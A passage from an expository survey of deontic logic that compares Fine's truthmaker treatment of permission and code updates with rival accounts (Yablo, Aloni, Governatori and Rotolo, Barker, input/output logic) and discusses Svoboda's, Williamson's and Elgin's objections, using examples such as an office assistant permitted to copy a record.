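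Yablo thinks that the rules about similarity, near-permissibility and purposes share a deeper fault. A permission should cancel the commands it overrides, so that they no longer influence how the person may use the permission. In the weight-lifting holiday, the order to carry rocks still influences how the worker may spend the day off. Or suppose the master forbids eating animals and then permits eating lobster. The third rule would permit only nibbling a lobster, because that was closer to permissible than eating a whole one. If the master's purpose was to get rocks up a hill, the fourth rule would favour a holiday on which the worker and some friends compete to carry the most rocks.

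Yablo is more hopeful about striking out requirements. The absurd results of a badly chosen list help to show what a good one looks like. For striking out requirements to add some worlds with Friday off and no other worlds, the list must be equivalent to two commands, "work on Friday" and another that allows Friday off. The permission removes only the first. Many commands could serve as the second, so Yablo needs a way to choose among them.

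Which worlds become permissible depends on why each was impermissible. After a permission to do A, a world remains impermissible if at least one reason it was impermissible does not imply A. If the worker is permitted to rest on Friday, a world where the worker rests on both Friday and Saturday remains impermissible, because it was impermissible partly due to resting on Saturday, which does not imply resting on Friday. A world where the worker rests only on Friday becomes permissible, because resting on Friday was the only reason it was impermissible. Under the same test, drinking the wine remains impermissible, and the worker does not have to spend Friday on anything resembling work.

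On Yablo's account, a world can stop being impermissible without becoming positively permissible. Suppose the master orders the worker to carry exactly one shovel and keep it clean, then permits the worker not to carry exactly one. Carrying two dirty shovels is still impermissible. Carrying none is no longer impermissible, but nothing about that situation bears on whether the worker would have kept a single shovel clean, so Yablo leaves its status indeterminate. This is awkward because a worker would probably take the new permission to mean that they may put the shovel down.

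Yablo also discusses permissions for things that were not strictly forbidden. Suppose the worker must work all this week, and the master then allows a trip to the beach on the worker's birthday. The birthday might be months away, so some permissible worlds already contain the trip, and in Lewis's game the permission changes nothing. But if the birthday falls this week, the worker should be able to go. Yablo suggests either applying the new rule anyway or treating the permission as if it came right after a tacit ban on the trip.

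Later work relies more heavily on truthmakers. *What difference might and may make* (2015) argues that Yablo's method of subtracting one proposition from another fails, and replaces it with a definition based on which truthmakers are parts of others. In *Permissive Updates* (2021), Yablo and Daniel Rothschild represent the rules in force by the truthmakers of "It's all OK", which play much the same role as the ideal actions in Fine's code of conduct.

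### Fine's rule for updating a code

Fine's rule revises the code directly. We keep all the old ideal actions. For each of them, we take the largest part that is compatible with the newly permitted action, fuse it with that action, and add the result to the code. If several actions comply with the new permission, we can do this for each complying action.

The update keeps the old ideal actions in the code, so it never withdraws a permission. It can remove obligations, because an obligation must also hold in the added actions.

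Suppose the worker has a six-day week. Let w₁ to w₆ be working on Monday to Saturday, w̄₅ and w̄₆ taking Friday and Saturday off, and v̄ staying away from the wine. The old code has a single ideal action:

w₁ ⊔ w₂ ⊔ w₃ ⊔ w₄ ⊔ w₅ ⊔ w₆ ⊔ v̄

The master now permits w̄₅. The largest part of the old action compatible with w̄₅ is everything except w₅, so the update adds:

w₁ ⊔ w₂ ⊔ w₃ ⊔ w₄ ⊔ w̄₅ ⊔ w₆ ⊔ v̄

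Taking Friday off is now permitted because the new ideal action includes w̄₅. Taking Saturday off is still not permitted because neither ideal action includes w̄₆. Working on Saturday and avoiding the wine remain obligatory because both ideal actions include them, while working on Friday has become optional.

The rule also gives the same code for all of Lewis's alternative lists, which led to different results when we struck out requirements. If we divide each day's work into a morning and an afternoon, working all the mornings and afternoons is the same action as working all the days. Another list offers wine as an alternative to work, but drinking the wine conflicts with the requirement never to drink it. Once we discard impossible combinations, only the full week's work without wine remains.

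In Fine's breakfast example, a diner has to eat either eggs and bacon or porridge, and is then given permission to leave out the bacon. Let e be eating eggs, b eating bacon, b̄ leaving out the bacon and p eating porridge. The old code is {e ⊔ b, p}, and the update adds e ⊔ b̄ and p ⊔ b̄. The diner can now have eggs alone, but still has to eat either eggs or porridge. In Lewis's game the permission would have no effect, because the diner could already avoid bacon by choosing porridge. Adding every world without bacon would permit too much, because the diner could then skip breakfast.

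If the diner is ordered to leave out the bacon, the natural counterpart of Lewis's rule for commands is to fuse each ideal action with b̄ and discard any result that nobody could perform. Eggs and bacon without bacon is impossible, so only porridge without bacon remains. The diner therefore can't have eggs alone, as they could if leaving out the bacon were optional.

### Where the update goes wrong

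The result for the six-day week depends on treating Friday's and Saturday's work as separate parts. Suppose the master instead ordered a single job covering both days, and the action space does not divide it. Taking Friday off is incompatible with this job, so the update drops all of it. The added ideal action contains Monday to Thursday's work, Friday off and no wine, but nothing about Saturday, so the worker no longer has to work that day. Taking Saturday off is still not permitted in Fine's main sense, but it is weakly permitted because it is compatible with the new ideal action.

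This may be the right result for a job that is useless unless someone works both days, such as tending a kiln that must burn for two days. It is wrong if the master mentioned the two days together only for convenience. Yablo's rule also depends on how finely we divide things, but it can err in the opposite direction. If the only reason we recognize is "the two-day job was not done", that reason does not imply that the worker took Friday off. A world where the worker rests only on Friday would remain impermissible, and the permission would have no effect.

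Dividing actions too finely can also cause trouble. Suppose Friday's work consists of climbing a hill and carrying rocks, and taking the day off excludes only carrying rocks. Fine's rule keeps the largest compatible part of the old action, so the worker would still have to climb the hill on a day off, which is a failure of clean cancellation. The master can avoid this by defining a day off so that it also excludes the climb.

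Sometimes there is no largest compatible part. Suppose the office assistant must copy and send a record by noon, and each task takes an hour. The manager then permits the assistant to attend a meeting that leaves only one hour free. The meeting is compatible with either task, but not with both. Neither task is part of the other, so the rule does not determine which to keep. We could extend the rule by adding one ideal action for each task, which would let the assistant choose between them. Or we could add the meeting alone, which would cancel both duties. If one task matters more, the manager may want neither result. When an ideal action has infinitely many parts, every compatible part may be contained in a larger compatible part.

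A further difficulty is that granting two permissions one after the other can permit doing both acts, even though P(A) and P(B) do not entail P(A and B). If the code is {□}, which imposes no duties, and the manager permits the assistant to copy or send the record, the new code is {□, c, s}, which does not permit doing both. But if the manager instead permits copying on Monday and sending on Tuesday, Monday's update gives {□, c}, and Tuesday's adds both s and c ⊔ s. The assistant may now copy and send the record, although the manager never mentioned doing both.

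An earlier ban on doing both does not prevent this. The ban gives the code {c̄, s̄}, since the assistant complies by leaving out either task. When the manager permits copying, c̄ has no compatible part except the null action, so the update adds c by itself. Because the ideal action c contains neither omission, the ban is no longer in force, and a later permission to send will add c ⊔ s. A manager who wants to keep the ban should repeat it after granting the permissions.

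Fine's rule also gives a definite answer to Cornides's puzzle. Let h be doing the homework, p playing and t watching television, with bars for omissions. Once we discard impossible combinations, the two commands give the code {p̄ ⊔ t̄, h ⊔ t̄, h ⊔ p}. The new permission is for t ⊔ h̄. Only p̄ remains from the first ideal action, so the update adds t ⊔ h̄ ⊔ p̄, which is watching television without doing homework or playing. This is a reasonable reading, but if Lewis is right that the case is unclear, the rule gives a more definite answer than the permission supports.

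### Equivalent permissions with different effects

Suppose the assistant must neither copy nor delete the record, so the code is {c̄ ⊔ d̄}. The manager now says, "You may copy the record." The largest part of the old action compatible with c is d̄, so the update adds c ⊔ d̄. The assistant may copy the record but still must not delete it.

If the manager instead says, "You may copy the record, or copy it and delete it," both c and c ⊔ d comply. The update for c again adds c ⊔ d̄. The null action is the only part of c̄ ⊔ d̄ compatible with c ⊔ d, so the update also adds c ⊔ d. Deleting the record is then permitted, and leaving it undeleted is no longer obligatory.

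The two permissions are true in the same possible worlds, so a rule that uses only that information to decide which worlds to add must treat them alike. Yablo's test for what remains impermissible also treats them alike, because any reason that implies one implies the other. Deleting the record does not imply copying it, so the ban on deletion would remain in force after either permission. That is right for the shorter permission, but the ban would rule out an option that the longer one explicitly offers.

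## Other logics that block the same inferences

Several theories, including truthmaker semantics, prevent an assistant with permission to copy a record from inferring that it may also delete it. The unwanted derivations combine free choice with either closure or the replacement of logical equivalents, and each rival theory gives up or restricts at least one of these principles. Some of the rivals depart less from ordinary logic than Fine's semantics does, so it matters what they lose by staying closer to it.

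### Free choice as something listeners infer

The most conservative approach keeps standard deontic logic and denies that free choice is a rule of logic at all. On this view, "you may copy the record or send it" literally means that at least one of the two is allowed. Listeners work out the rest from what the speaker chose not to say. Angelika Kratzer and Junko Shimoyama described reasoning of this kind in 2002 for indefinite phrases, and Danny Fox developed it for "or" in 2007. In the office, it goes roughly like this:

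1. The manager could have said simply "you may copy the record". When sending is also in question, that would suggest that copying is allowed and sending is not.
2. The manager avoided saying this, so presumably it is not true that only copying is allowed. By the same reasoning, it is not true that only sending is allowed.
3. At least one of them is allowed, so both are.

This blocks the permission explosion because the reasoning starts from what the manager said. "You may copy the record or delete it" still follows from "you may copy the record", but the manager never said it, so nobody can ask why the manager preferred it to something simpler. An assistant that reasons this way has to keep the manager's statements separate from its own conclusions.

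The main evidence for the approach comes from negation. People take "you may not copy or delete the record" to forbid both. Standard deontic logic predicts this, since P(A or B) is false only if P(A) and P(B) are both false. Fine's semantics does not, because it makes P(A or B) equivalent to P(A) and P(B) together, so denying P(A or B) means only that at least one permission is missing. To forbid both, a manager who uses Fine's semantics should instead state an obligation to do neither, since only c̄ ⊔ d̄ complies with "neither copy nor delete".

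Barker (2010), in *Free choice permission as resource-sensitive reasoning*, raises three difficulties for conversational accounts. First, speakers can usually cancel what listeners merely infer, but "you may copy it or send it, although in fact you may not copy it" sounds like a contradiction. Second, free choice persists even when the speaker lacks the knowledge that the conversational reasoning assumes. Someone who says "I don't know whether you may have an apple or a pear" can mean that they don't know whether a choice of fruit is on offer. Third, Fox's version adds that the listener may not do both, which should make it contradictory to say "you may do whatever you like with the record, so you may certainly copy it or send it", but it isn't. Barker notes that game-theoretic versions by Michael Franke and Robert van Rooij avoid this last problem.

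Maria Aloni's 2022 account also keeps possible worlds but relies on a bias in how people picture sentences instead of on reasoning about the speaker. A set of worlds supports "A or B" if it divides into a part where A holds and a part where B holds. Logically, one of the parts may be empty, but Aloni proposes that people neglect such empty possibilities. They therefore hear "you may copy or send" as requiring some permissible worlds where the assistant copies the record and some where the assistant sends it. This gives free choice, and negated permissions still forbid both options.

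Sentences understood in this way give the wanted results on the first five of the eight tests. For instance, "you may copy" does not imply "you may copy, or copy and delete", because the longer sentence now requires a permissible world with deletion. The two descriptions are true in the same worlds, but the enrichment gives them different meanings because it applies to each "or" in the sentence. Possible-worlds semantics can therefore handle more cases than the earlier derivations suggested, as long as the meaning people grasp is not just a set of worlds.

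Aloni's account differs from Fine's when a sentence does not name the options it covers. Suppose the assistant may copy the record to the office server but not to a memory stick. On Aloni's account, "you may copy the record" is true because some permissible world contains copying. On Fine's condition, it is false. Similarly, God's permission to Eve to eat infinitely many apples contains no "or", so neglecting empty possibilities does not determine which selections of apples are acceptable.

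### Free choice with a guard

Governatori and Rotolo keep free choice as a rule of inference but restrict it to options that are not forbidden. They argue that the unrestricted rule is wrong even without an explosion. At a formal dinner, guests may eat or talk, but they must not talk while eating. Unrestricted free choice gives them permission to do each. Once a guest starts eating, talking is both permitted and forbidden, and once a guest starts talking, so is eating. A guest could avoid the conflict only by doing neither, which leaves little free choice.

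Their basic system has two axioms for strict permission:

- If "A or B" is strictly permitted and A is forbidden, then B is strictly permitted.
- If "A or B" is strictly permitted and neither A nor B is forbidden, then both are strictly permitted.

The order matters when there are more than two options. Suppose someone may do any of five things, and other rules forbid the first three. The first axiom removes the forbidden options one at a time, and the second then permits the two that remain. A single rule that removed some forbidden options and permitted all the others would wrongly permit the third if someone applied it after removing only two. The two axioms already imply a variant that Governatori and Rotolo present as stronger, on which A is strictly permitted whenever "A or B" is and A is not forbidden. It follows because B is either forbidden or not.

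The guard prevents contradictions, but it does little to limit a permission to what its author meant. Governatori and Rotolo still let logically equivalent sentences replace each other, so permission to copy the record implies permission to either copy it or copy and delete it. If nothing forbids the combination, the assistant may do both, so the manager has to rely entirely on prohibitions to protect the record.

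Even a ban on deleting the record may not imply a ban on copying and deleting it, because obligations are not closed under logical consequence in four of Governatori and Rotolo's six systems. Their approach allows the manager to add closure for obligations alone. In the other two systems, both obligations and strict permissions are closed under logical consequence. The second ban then follows from the first, but once anything is strictly permitted, so is everything that is not forbidden. Governatori and Rotolo call this a "controlled" explosion. It also occurs in the first four systems if someone strictly permits a logical truth.

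Fine's semantics weakens the dinner example as an objection to unrestricted free choice. One ideal action can consist of eating without talking and another of talking without eating, so each is permitted but doing both is not. No contradiction arises when a guest starts to eat, because the permission to talk covers talking only as part of an ideal action, and no ideal action includes both.

Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, build exceptions into the steps of a proof. Each step carries two sets of conditions, one for what the assumptions must imply and one for what they must not. In their example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the small leather boxes used in Jewish prayer, unless it is night. "It is night" goes into the second set and blocks the conclusion if the assumptions imply it. The same device can restrict free choice, with "deletion is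 forbidden" as the exception to the step from permission to copy or delete to permission to delete.

The two approaches disagree about conflicting norms. Suppose one norm requires the assistant to delete a record and another requires keeping it. Default reasoning can then lead to two consistent sets of conclusions, one for each duty. Piazza and Sabatini accept a conclusion if it belongs to at least one such set, because they think a more sceptical reasoner would miss too many obligations. Governatori and Rotolo accept neither duty until someone establishes which norm is stronger. The sceptical policy seems better here, because an assistant who wrongly deletes the record may be unable to recover it.

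### Permission as a conditional

The possible-worlds definition of strict permission fails test 3 because its conditional requires every case of copying the record to meet all demands. Nicholas Asher and Daniel Bonevac (2005) use a weaker conditional. In Governatori and Rotolo's summary, A is strictly permitted if doing A leads to no sanction, and obligatory if not doing A leads to a sanction.

Ordinary conditionals show why the weakening helps. "If you strike this match, it will light" can be true when "if you soak this match and strike it, it will light" is false. Likewise, copying the record may lead to no sanction even though copying and deleting it does. But a weaker conditional isn't enough by itself, because free choice would bring back the unwanted permission if we could replace "copy" with "copy, or copy and delete" in the "if" clause. Asher and Bonevac therefore give up such replacements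 in "if" clauses, as Fine does. Their free choice inference holds only by default, so further information can defeat it.

Governatori and Rotolo raise two objections. The first concerns a restaurant where diners may have soup or an egg roll but not both. Asher and Bonevac represent "not both" by saying that at least one of the two separate permissions fails. This misdescribes the offer, because a diner may take either dish, but not both.

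The second objection concerns a card game in which the first player must not play a trump. "It is forbidden to play a trump" and "it is obligatory not to play a trump" seem to mean the same thing, but in Asher and Bonevac's system the first denies that playing a trump is free of sanctions, while the second is a conditional about what happens if the player does not refrain from playing one. Without replacement, even "not refraining from playing a trump" and "playing a trump" may behave differently. Fine avoids this double-negation problem because the same actions comply with both descriptions. He still distinguishes the absence of permission from a duty to refrain, but someone who has said nothing about deletion has reason to want that distinction.

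### Permission as a resource that runs out

Barker treats permission as something people can use up, following unpublished work by Gert-Jan Lokhorst from 1997. The underlying system is linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. In linear logic, we have to use each assumption exactly once, whereas classical logic lets us use an assumption as often as we like or ignore it.

Linear logic distinguishes two ways of offering alternatives. A cook has enough sugar and eggs to make either a meringue or a cake, but not both. The offer is "meringue & cake" if the guest chooses between them, and "meringue ⊕ cake" if the cook does. A third connective, ⊗, expresses doing both together, which would require ingredients for both desserts.

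Let δ mean that all is as it should be. Barker writes permission to do A as A ⊸ δ, which means that A, together with the permission, yields δ and uses both up. Free choice then takes this form:

(A ⊕ B) ⊸ δ implies (A ⊸ δ) & (B ⊸ δ).

To prove it, suppose we have the permission on the left. From A we can derive A ⊕ B, and then δ, and likewise from B. The permission therefore supports either conclusion, and its holder may choose which, but can use the permission only once. For example, an offer of an apple or a pear permits one piece of fruit, and neither permits nor forbids a second.

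Barker illustrates test 3 with someone who has permission to eat an apple, eats it, and kills the postman. We can't derive δ, because that would require ignoring the killing. The same restriction distinguishes "copy" from "copy, or copy and delete", since deriving the first from the second would require discarding the deletion.

The account also gives an answer to test 6 that helps with moving a record. Permission to copy the record and delete it does not imply permission to delete it, because deletion alone does not meet all the permission's requirements. Fine's semantics allows that inference, so the manager had to add an obligation to make moving the record safe.

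Linear logic also distinguishes doing something once from doing it twice. In Fine's semantics, c ⊔ c is c, so a manager who cares how many copies the assistant makes has to represent the first and second copies as different actions. Linear logic keeps track of repetitions automatically, so it can express that the patient may eat one cookie but not several.

Test 5 is less clear. Barker holds that "you may eat an apple and you may eat a pear" can permit eating both. Using both permissions yields δ twice, so the result depends on whether having δ twice counts as having it once. If it does, a manager who separately permits sending and deleting has also permitted doing both, which the manager may not have wanted.

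Barker expresses obligation as δ ⊸ A, which means that A follows if all is as it should be. This implies δ ⊸ (A ⊕ B), so Ross's inference is valid for the "or" that gives the agent no choice. But δ ⊸ A does not imply δ ⊸ (A & B), which would let the agent choose to burn the letter. Fine's distinction between plain and free-choice obligation separates the same two readings. Test 8 fails because obligation, δ ⊸ A, does not imply permission, A ⊸ δ, although Barker remarks in passing that everything obligatory is at least permitted.

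Barker's treatment of negation reverses Fox's. For Barker, free choice is part of the literal meaning, and conversation explains why "you may not eat this apple or this pear" forbids both. The literal meaning is only that at least one of them is forbidden. But an informed and helpful speaker who meant only one would have named it, so listeners conclude that both are forbidden. If the speaker is a babysitter who has forgotten which fruit the parents ruled out, a careful child will still eat neither. An assistant that takes such a ban literally is therefore safe only if it also avoids anything that might be forbidden.

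### Explicit reasons and explicit norms

Other logics track where an obligation or permission comes from. Faroldi and Protopopescu (2019), in *A hyperintensional logical framework for deontic reasons*, argue that reasons are hyperintensional and base their logic on justification logic. In justification logic, t:A means that t is a reason for A. If s is a reason for "if A then B" and t is a reason for A, then s and t combined are a reason for B.

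Whether this blocks Ross's inference depends on the constant specification, a list of the logical truths for which there are reasons. Suppose t is a reason to mail the letter. If the list includes a reason for "if the letter is mailed, it is mailed or burned", we can combine it with t into a reason for mailing or burning the letter. If not, the inference fails. Even when the inference succeeds, the combined reason differs from t and shows that it came only from the order to mail the letter and some logic.

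Faroldi's *Deontic Modals are Hyperintensional* (2019) makes the larger claim that Ross's paradox, free choice permission and several other puzzles disappear if deontic operators are hyperintensional. Giving up replacement of logical equivalents blocks some of the bad derivations. But it does not explain why someone who may copy or send the record may copy it, so a theory meant to validate free choice still has to account for that inference separately.

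Input/output logic represents norms as rules instead of as sentences that are true or false. Piazza and Sabatini describe these rules as taking a situation as input and giving what is required or permitted in it as output. The original systems let us weaken the output, so a rule that requires mailing the letter also requires mailing or burning it. Later versions drop weakening but still let us combine outputs and replace them with logical equivalents.

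David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre added permissions in 2003. In one of their definitions, something is positively permitted if we can derive it from the obligations and at most one explicit permission. Without weakening, permission to copy the record does not yield permission to copy or delete it. Two permissions do not yield permission to do both, because a derivation can use only one of them. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, because a derivation can also use no explicit permission.

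Free choice fails, however, because a rule that permits copying or sending the record outputs only "copy or send", its equivalents, and combinations of these with whatever is obligatory. A manager can get around this by writing a separate permission for each option. This is inconvenient but transparent, and it may be the easiest solution for a short list of rules.

### The eight tests compared

In the table, "yes" means the account licenses the inference. The guarded free choice column covers Governatori and Rotolo's four systems without closure. The column for the conditional applies when we can't add anything to its "if" clause or remove anything from it, except by default free choice. The input/output column covers the version without weakening.

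| Inference | Wanted | Fine's codes | Standard logic | Neglect of empty possibilities | Guarded free choice | Conditional | Linear logic | Input/output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. P(A or B) to P(A) | yes | yes | no, but listeners infer it | yes | unless A is forbidden | by default | yes | no |
| 2. P(A) to P(A or B) | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| 3. P(A) to P(A and B) | no | no | no | no | unless "A and B" is forbidden | no | no | no |
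| 4. P(A) to P(B), for logical equivalents | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| 5. P(A) and P(B) to P(A and B) | no | no | no | no | unless "A and B" is forbidden | no | unclear | no |
| 6. P(A and B) to P(A) | disputed | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 7. O(A) to O(A or B) | disputed | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes, if the agent has no choice | no |
| 8. O(A) to P(A) | disputed | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |

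Fine's semantics, Aloni's account and the conditional all give the wanted results on the first five tests, though the conditional gives the first only by default, so the tests alone cannot establish that permission needs truthmakers. A stronger reason to prefer Fine's semantics is that it covers every way of doing what is permitted, including ways that nobody mentions. Anyone who finds this too strict for ordinary speech has good reason to prefer Aloni's account.

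### Does permission need a hyperintensional logic?

Svoboda's *Are Deontic Modals Hyperintensional?* argues that avoiding paradoxes should not be the main reason for choosing a logic. Removing rules makes any logic safer, and the safest logic would license no inferences. A useful logic must also be ambitious, meaning that it licenses as many correct inferences as possible. Svoboda is criticizing Faroldi and the logician Daniela Glavaničová, not Fine, but the objection applies to anyone who gives up replacement.

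Svoboda offers three inferences that a hyperintensional logic might lose:

- Nobody may drive a motor vehicle on a certain road, and every electric pick-up is a motor vehicle. So Jim may not drive an electric pick-up there.
- Jim ought to visit all his cousins, and Tim is one of them. So Jim ought to visit Tim.
- Nobody may draw a square on the blackboard. So it cannot be true that Tom may draw a regular quadrilateral there, because squares and regular quadrilaterals are the same figures.

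Belief differs from obligation. Jim can believe that he has visited all his cousins without believing that he has visited Tim, if he doesn't know that Tim is a cousin. But his ignorance does not cancel his duty to visit Tim. This is a strong objection to Glavaničová's argument, which infers from an analogy with knowledge and belief that deontic operators are hyperintensional.

Fine's semantics can recover all three inferences if we describe the actions correctly. The actions that comply with "draw a square" and "draw a regular quadrilateral" are the same, so the two instructions have the same content. Visiting all the cousins is a fusion that includes visiting Tim. If the rule about vehicles is an obligation not to drive any of them, every ideal action includes not driving the pick-up. We could not recover this third inference if we wrote the rule as a denial of permission, because Fine's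 P(drive a motor vehicle) is false even if only one vehicle is off limits.

These repairs build the facts about cousins and vehicles into the choice of actions instead of stating them as premises in the logic, so whoever sets up the action space has to know these facts and keep them up to date. Svoboda's complaint therefore still has some force as a point about convenience, though it does not show that the inferences are lost.

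Svoboda also criticizes one of Faroldi's main arguments. "You ought to drive" and "you ought to drive, or drive and drink" are logically equivalent in what they require, but Faroldi argues that they express different obligations because the second makes drinking and driving acceptable. Svoboda replies that this is only a variant of Ross's paradox. Someone who ought to drive can fulfil that duty while singing, smoking or drinking, and whether doing both is acceptable depends on what else the rules forbid.

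For obligation, Fine's plain clause agrees with Svoboda, since the two descriptions are obligatory under the same codes. The argument is much better for permission. "You may drive, or drive and drink" offers an option that "you may drive" does not. Svoboda's point about fulfilling a duty does not help here, because the question is what the speaker has allowed.

Svoboda adds that replacing a sentence with a logically equivalent one causes no real trouble if neither contains "or". For example, "You ought to drive and drive and drive" is odd, but it requires nothing more than "You ought to drive". The best reply is the story of Eve, in which two equivalent descriptions of infinitely many apples seem to permit different things, though neither contains "or". Faroldi also uses that story, but Svoboda calls the argument bizarre and skips it.

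### Fine and Williamson on language and reality

Williamson's case against hyperintensionalism in the 2026 debate is broader. Besides furze and gorse, his examples of mistaking language for the world include concluding that "Mary is either guilty or not guilty" and "John is either guilty or not guilty" express different propositions because only the first is about Mary. Williamson thinks they express the same proposition, because both are true in every possible world. He takes what a sentence is about to be a feature of the conversation, not of the proposition.

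Fine does not accept that reality is as coarse as Williamson thinks, but he replies that the sentences could differ even if it were. The difference would depend on which facts each sentence relates to, as in the ice cream example. Only the sentence about Mary, not the one about John, relates to facts about her guilt or innocence.

Only the point about sentences matters for permission. We can distinguish an offer to copy the record or not copy it from an offer to delete it or not delete it without deciding whether the two logical truths are different propositions or correspond to different parts of reality.

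Much of the rest of the debate between Williamson and Fine does not bear directly on permission. They disagree about whether "the statement that grass is green is true because grass is green" shows that "because" is hyperintensional, which is a question about explanation. Williamson also argues that "torturing babies for fun" and "wrongly torturing babies for fun" pick out the same property, assuming that such torture is necessarily wrong. Fine answers that its wrongness is a normative necessity, not a metaphysical one. That dispute is about what moral words refer to rather than which options a permission contains.

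In an exchange about conditional instructions, Fine argues that truthmaker semantics, unlike possible-worlds semantics, can reduce every instruction to a list of alternative plans and still allow one conditional inside another, as in "if it's drafty, then if you're feeling cold, shut the door". Reducing instructions to plans can make them simpler to follow, even though the logic is more complicated.

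Williamson would instead treat the "if" in an instruction as the material conditional, on which "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. This lets us merge "if it's drafty" and "if you're feeling cold" into a single condition. But it also makes "if it rains, take an umbrella" apply when it rains and there is a strong wind, an inference that Fine's semantics in *Compliance and Command III* blocks. Williamson's reading is simpler and suits instructions without exceptions, but a general rule with exceptions would have to include them all in its condition.

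Williamson also points out that possible-worlds semantics has been a stable framework since Saul Kripke's work around 1960, with uses in mathematics, computer science and economics. Hyperintensional logicians still work with many different systems. Fine concedes that nobody has yet done for them what Kripke did for modal logic, but says the work is still at an early stage. The table supports Williamson on this point, since even the accounts that reject replacement differ over whether permission to do two things includes permission to do one. Both philosophers think successful applications would be the best evidence for a framework.

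Williamson doesn't directly answer Fine's example of Johnny, who turns permission to have ice cream into permission to have chocolate as well. He generally explains apparent counterexamples by unreliable rules of thumb, and Fox and Aloni offer roughly this kind of explanation for free choice. If Fox or Aloni is right, Johnny's mistake is to treat something people read into an "or" as a rule that he can apply to any equivalent sentence. Fine holds that the sentences Johnny swaps were never equivalent in meaning. On both accounts Johnny may not have the chocolate, but only Fine's gives a literal-minded reader a truth condition for "may" that rules it out without a separate theory of conversation or of how people picture sentences.

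## Side effects and actions that cannot be separated into parts

Fine's truth condition protects the client's record because copying and deleting are separate actions. But a single action can have two effects. If one keystroke both copied the record and deleted the original, it would be harder to say which part the manager had permitted. Elgin argues that cases like this refute Fine's clause for "and", and that they threaten the whole idea of exact compliance.

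### One button and two beakers

Jack is in a room with two empty beakers. Jill tells him to fill one with a liquid called Red and the other with a liquid called Blue. He finds a jug of Blue but no jug of Red. There is also a button, which fills one beaker with Red, half-fills the other with Blue, and does nothing else. Jack presses the button and then tops up the half-full beaker from the jug.

Let u be pressing the button and v topping up the beaker, so that Jack's whole action is u ⊔ v. Elgin's argument has three premises:

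1. Jack has complied with Jill's command.
2. If Jack has complied with it, he has done so by performing u ⊔ v.
3. If Fine's semantics is correct, Jack has not complied with it by performing u ⊔ v.

It follows that Fine's semantics is incorrect. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the semantics has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 rests on intuition. If Jill saw the two full beakers and asked Jack when he was going to comply, the question would be odd, and it would be unreasonable to berate him for failing.

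Elgin supports premise 2 by pointing out that someone who knew only that Jack had performed u ⊔ v could conclude that he had complied. So either u ⊔ v or one of its parts must comply. Elgin counts only two smaller parts, u and v, and neither complies, because pressing the button leaves one beaker half empty and topping up that beaker does nothing about Red. Therefore u ⊔ v itself must comply.

Premise 3 depends on Fine's clause for "and", which requires u ⊔ v to be the fusion of an action that complies with "fill one beaker with Red" and one that complies with "fill one beaker with Blue". Elgin finds no such action for either command. Pressing the button does too much for the Red command, because it also half-fills a beaker with Blue, which is irrelevant to that command. It also does too little for the Blue command. Topping up does nothing towards the Red command and only half of what the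 Blue command requires. The whole action does too much for either command alone.

Elgin accepts that fusing an action that complies with A and an action that complies with B always gives a way of complying with "A and B", but denies that this is the only way. Similar cases count against Fine's account of what contravenes "A or B", which also uses fusions.

The case so far does not threaten the idea of exact compliance, because everything Jack does is relevant to Jill's command as a whole. Elgin's stronger version does. Jill says only "Fill a beaker with Red", and Jack presses the button. He has done what she asked, but he has also half-filled the other beaker with Blue. Elgin sees no plausible part of the press that fills a beaker with Red and does nothing else. A better clause for "and" would not help, because this command contains no "and".

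If Elgin is right that no action exactly complies here, Fine's truth conditions give absurd results. Filling a beaker with Red could never be obligatory, because no ideal action would contain an action that complies. It would also be permitted under every code, even one that forbids pressing the button, because there would be no complying actions to check. In *Truthmaker Semantics in Linguistics*, Jago rules out such gaps by definition, requiring every basic sentence in a model to have at least one truthmaker. Anyone who applies the semantics to Jack's room then has to decide what that truthmaker is.

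### Dividing the button press

Elgin's paper is an undated draft, and nobody seems to have published a reply to it. An obvious reply is that the press has finer parts. Let r be filling one beaker with Red and h be half-filling the other with Blue, so that u is r ⊔ h. Then r complies with the Red command, h ⊔ v complies with the Blue command, and their fusion is exactly what Jack did. In the stronger version, r is the complying part that Elgin could not find.

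Elgin denies that the press divides in this way. Jack moves his finger once, and he cannot perform r without h. That inability does not settle the matter, because an action space already contains fusions that nobody could perform, such as deleting the record and not deleting it. But it does make r odd to offer someone as guidance.

Whether r is a genuine part depends on what actions are. *What the States of Truthmaker Semantics Could (Not) Be* (Silva 2024) compares two views of what truthmakers in general are. They might be concrete chunks of reality, such as events, or abstract constructions out of particular things and their properties. If the press is a concrete event, it is hard to identify the part of it that concerns Red. But an action constructed from Jack, one beaker and the relation of filling with Red clearly differs from one constructed from Jack, the other beaker and the relation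 of filling with Blue. Silva prefers abstract constructions, partly because the semantics needs impossible states and it is hard to believe in impossible concrete things.

Identifying the action by its result would leave out what Jack does, even though one beaker's being full of Red is plainly a separate state from the other's being half full of Blue. As Elgin notes, a main motivation for Fine's approach to commands is that they concern what someone does, not the resulting situation. If Jill had filled the beaker, the result would be the same, but Jack would not have complied. We can add Jack to the description, as in "Jack brings it about that a beaker is full of Red", but this is just another description of r.

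An action complies loosely if it contains a part that complies. The press therefore complies loosely if r is one of its parts. If the press has no such part, as Elgin holds, it does not comply even loosely, so appealing to loose compliance does not help either.

A better reply accepts that the press is indivisible. Elgin introduces exactness as the requirement that no part of the action is irrelevant. Embry (2014), in *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?*, suggests the same reading of Fine, on which a state is wholly relevant to a sentence if it is relevant and has no irrelevant parts. If the press has no smaller parts, it has no irrelevant ones, so u exactly complies with "fill one beaker with Red". By the same standard, u ⊔ v exactly complies with "fill one beaker with Blue", because each step contributes some of the Blue. The fusion of u and u ⊔ v is u ⊔ v, so Fine's clause for "and"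 counts Jack's action as complying after all.

Elgin would presumably answer that the press does more than Jill asked, whether or not it has parts. But then exactness would depend on an action's effects, and almost every ordinary action has effects beyond those mentioned in the command, such as the noise of shutting a door.

The reply saves the semantics for commands but weakens its treatment of permissions. If u exactly complies with "fill a beaker with Red" and the code is {□, u}, then permission to fill a beaker with Red is permission to press the button, and so to dispense Blue as well. Exact compliance excludes additions to an action, such as deleting a record after copying it, but it cannot exclude an effect of an indivisible action.

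### Starting from inexact truthmaking

Fine defines an inexact truthmaker as a state that contains an exact one. In *A plea for inexact truthmaking*, Deigan (2020) argues that no such definition works and that the semantics should start from the inexact relation instead.

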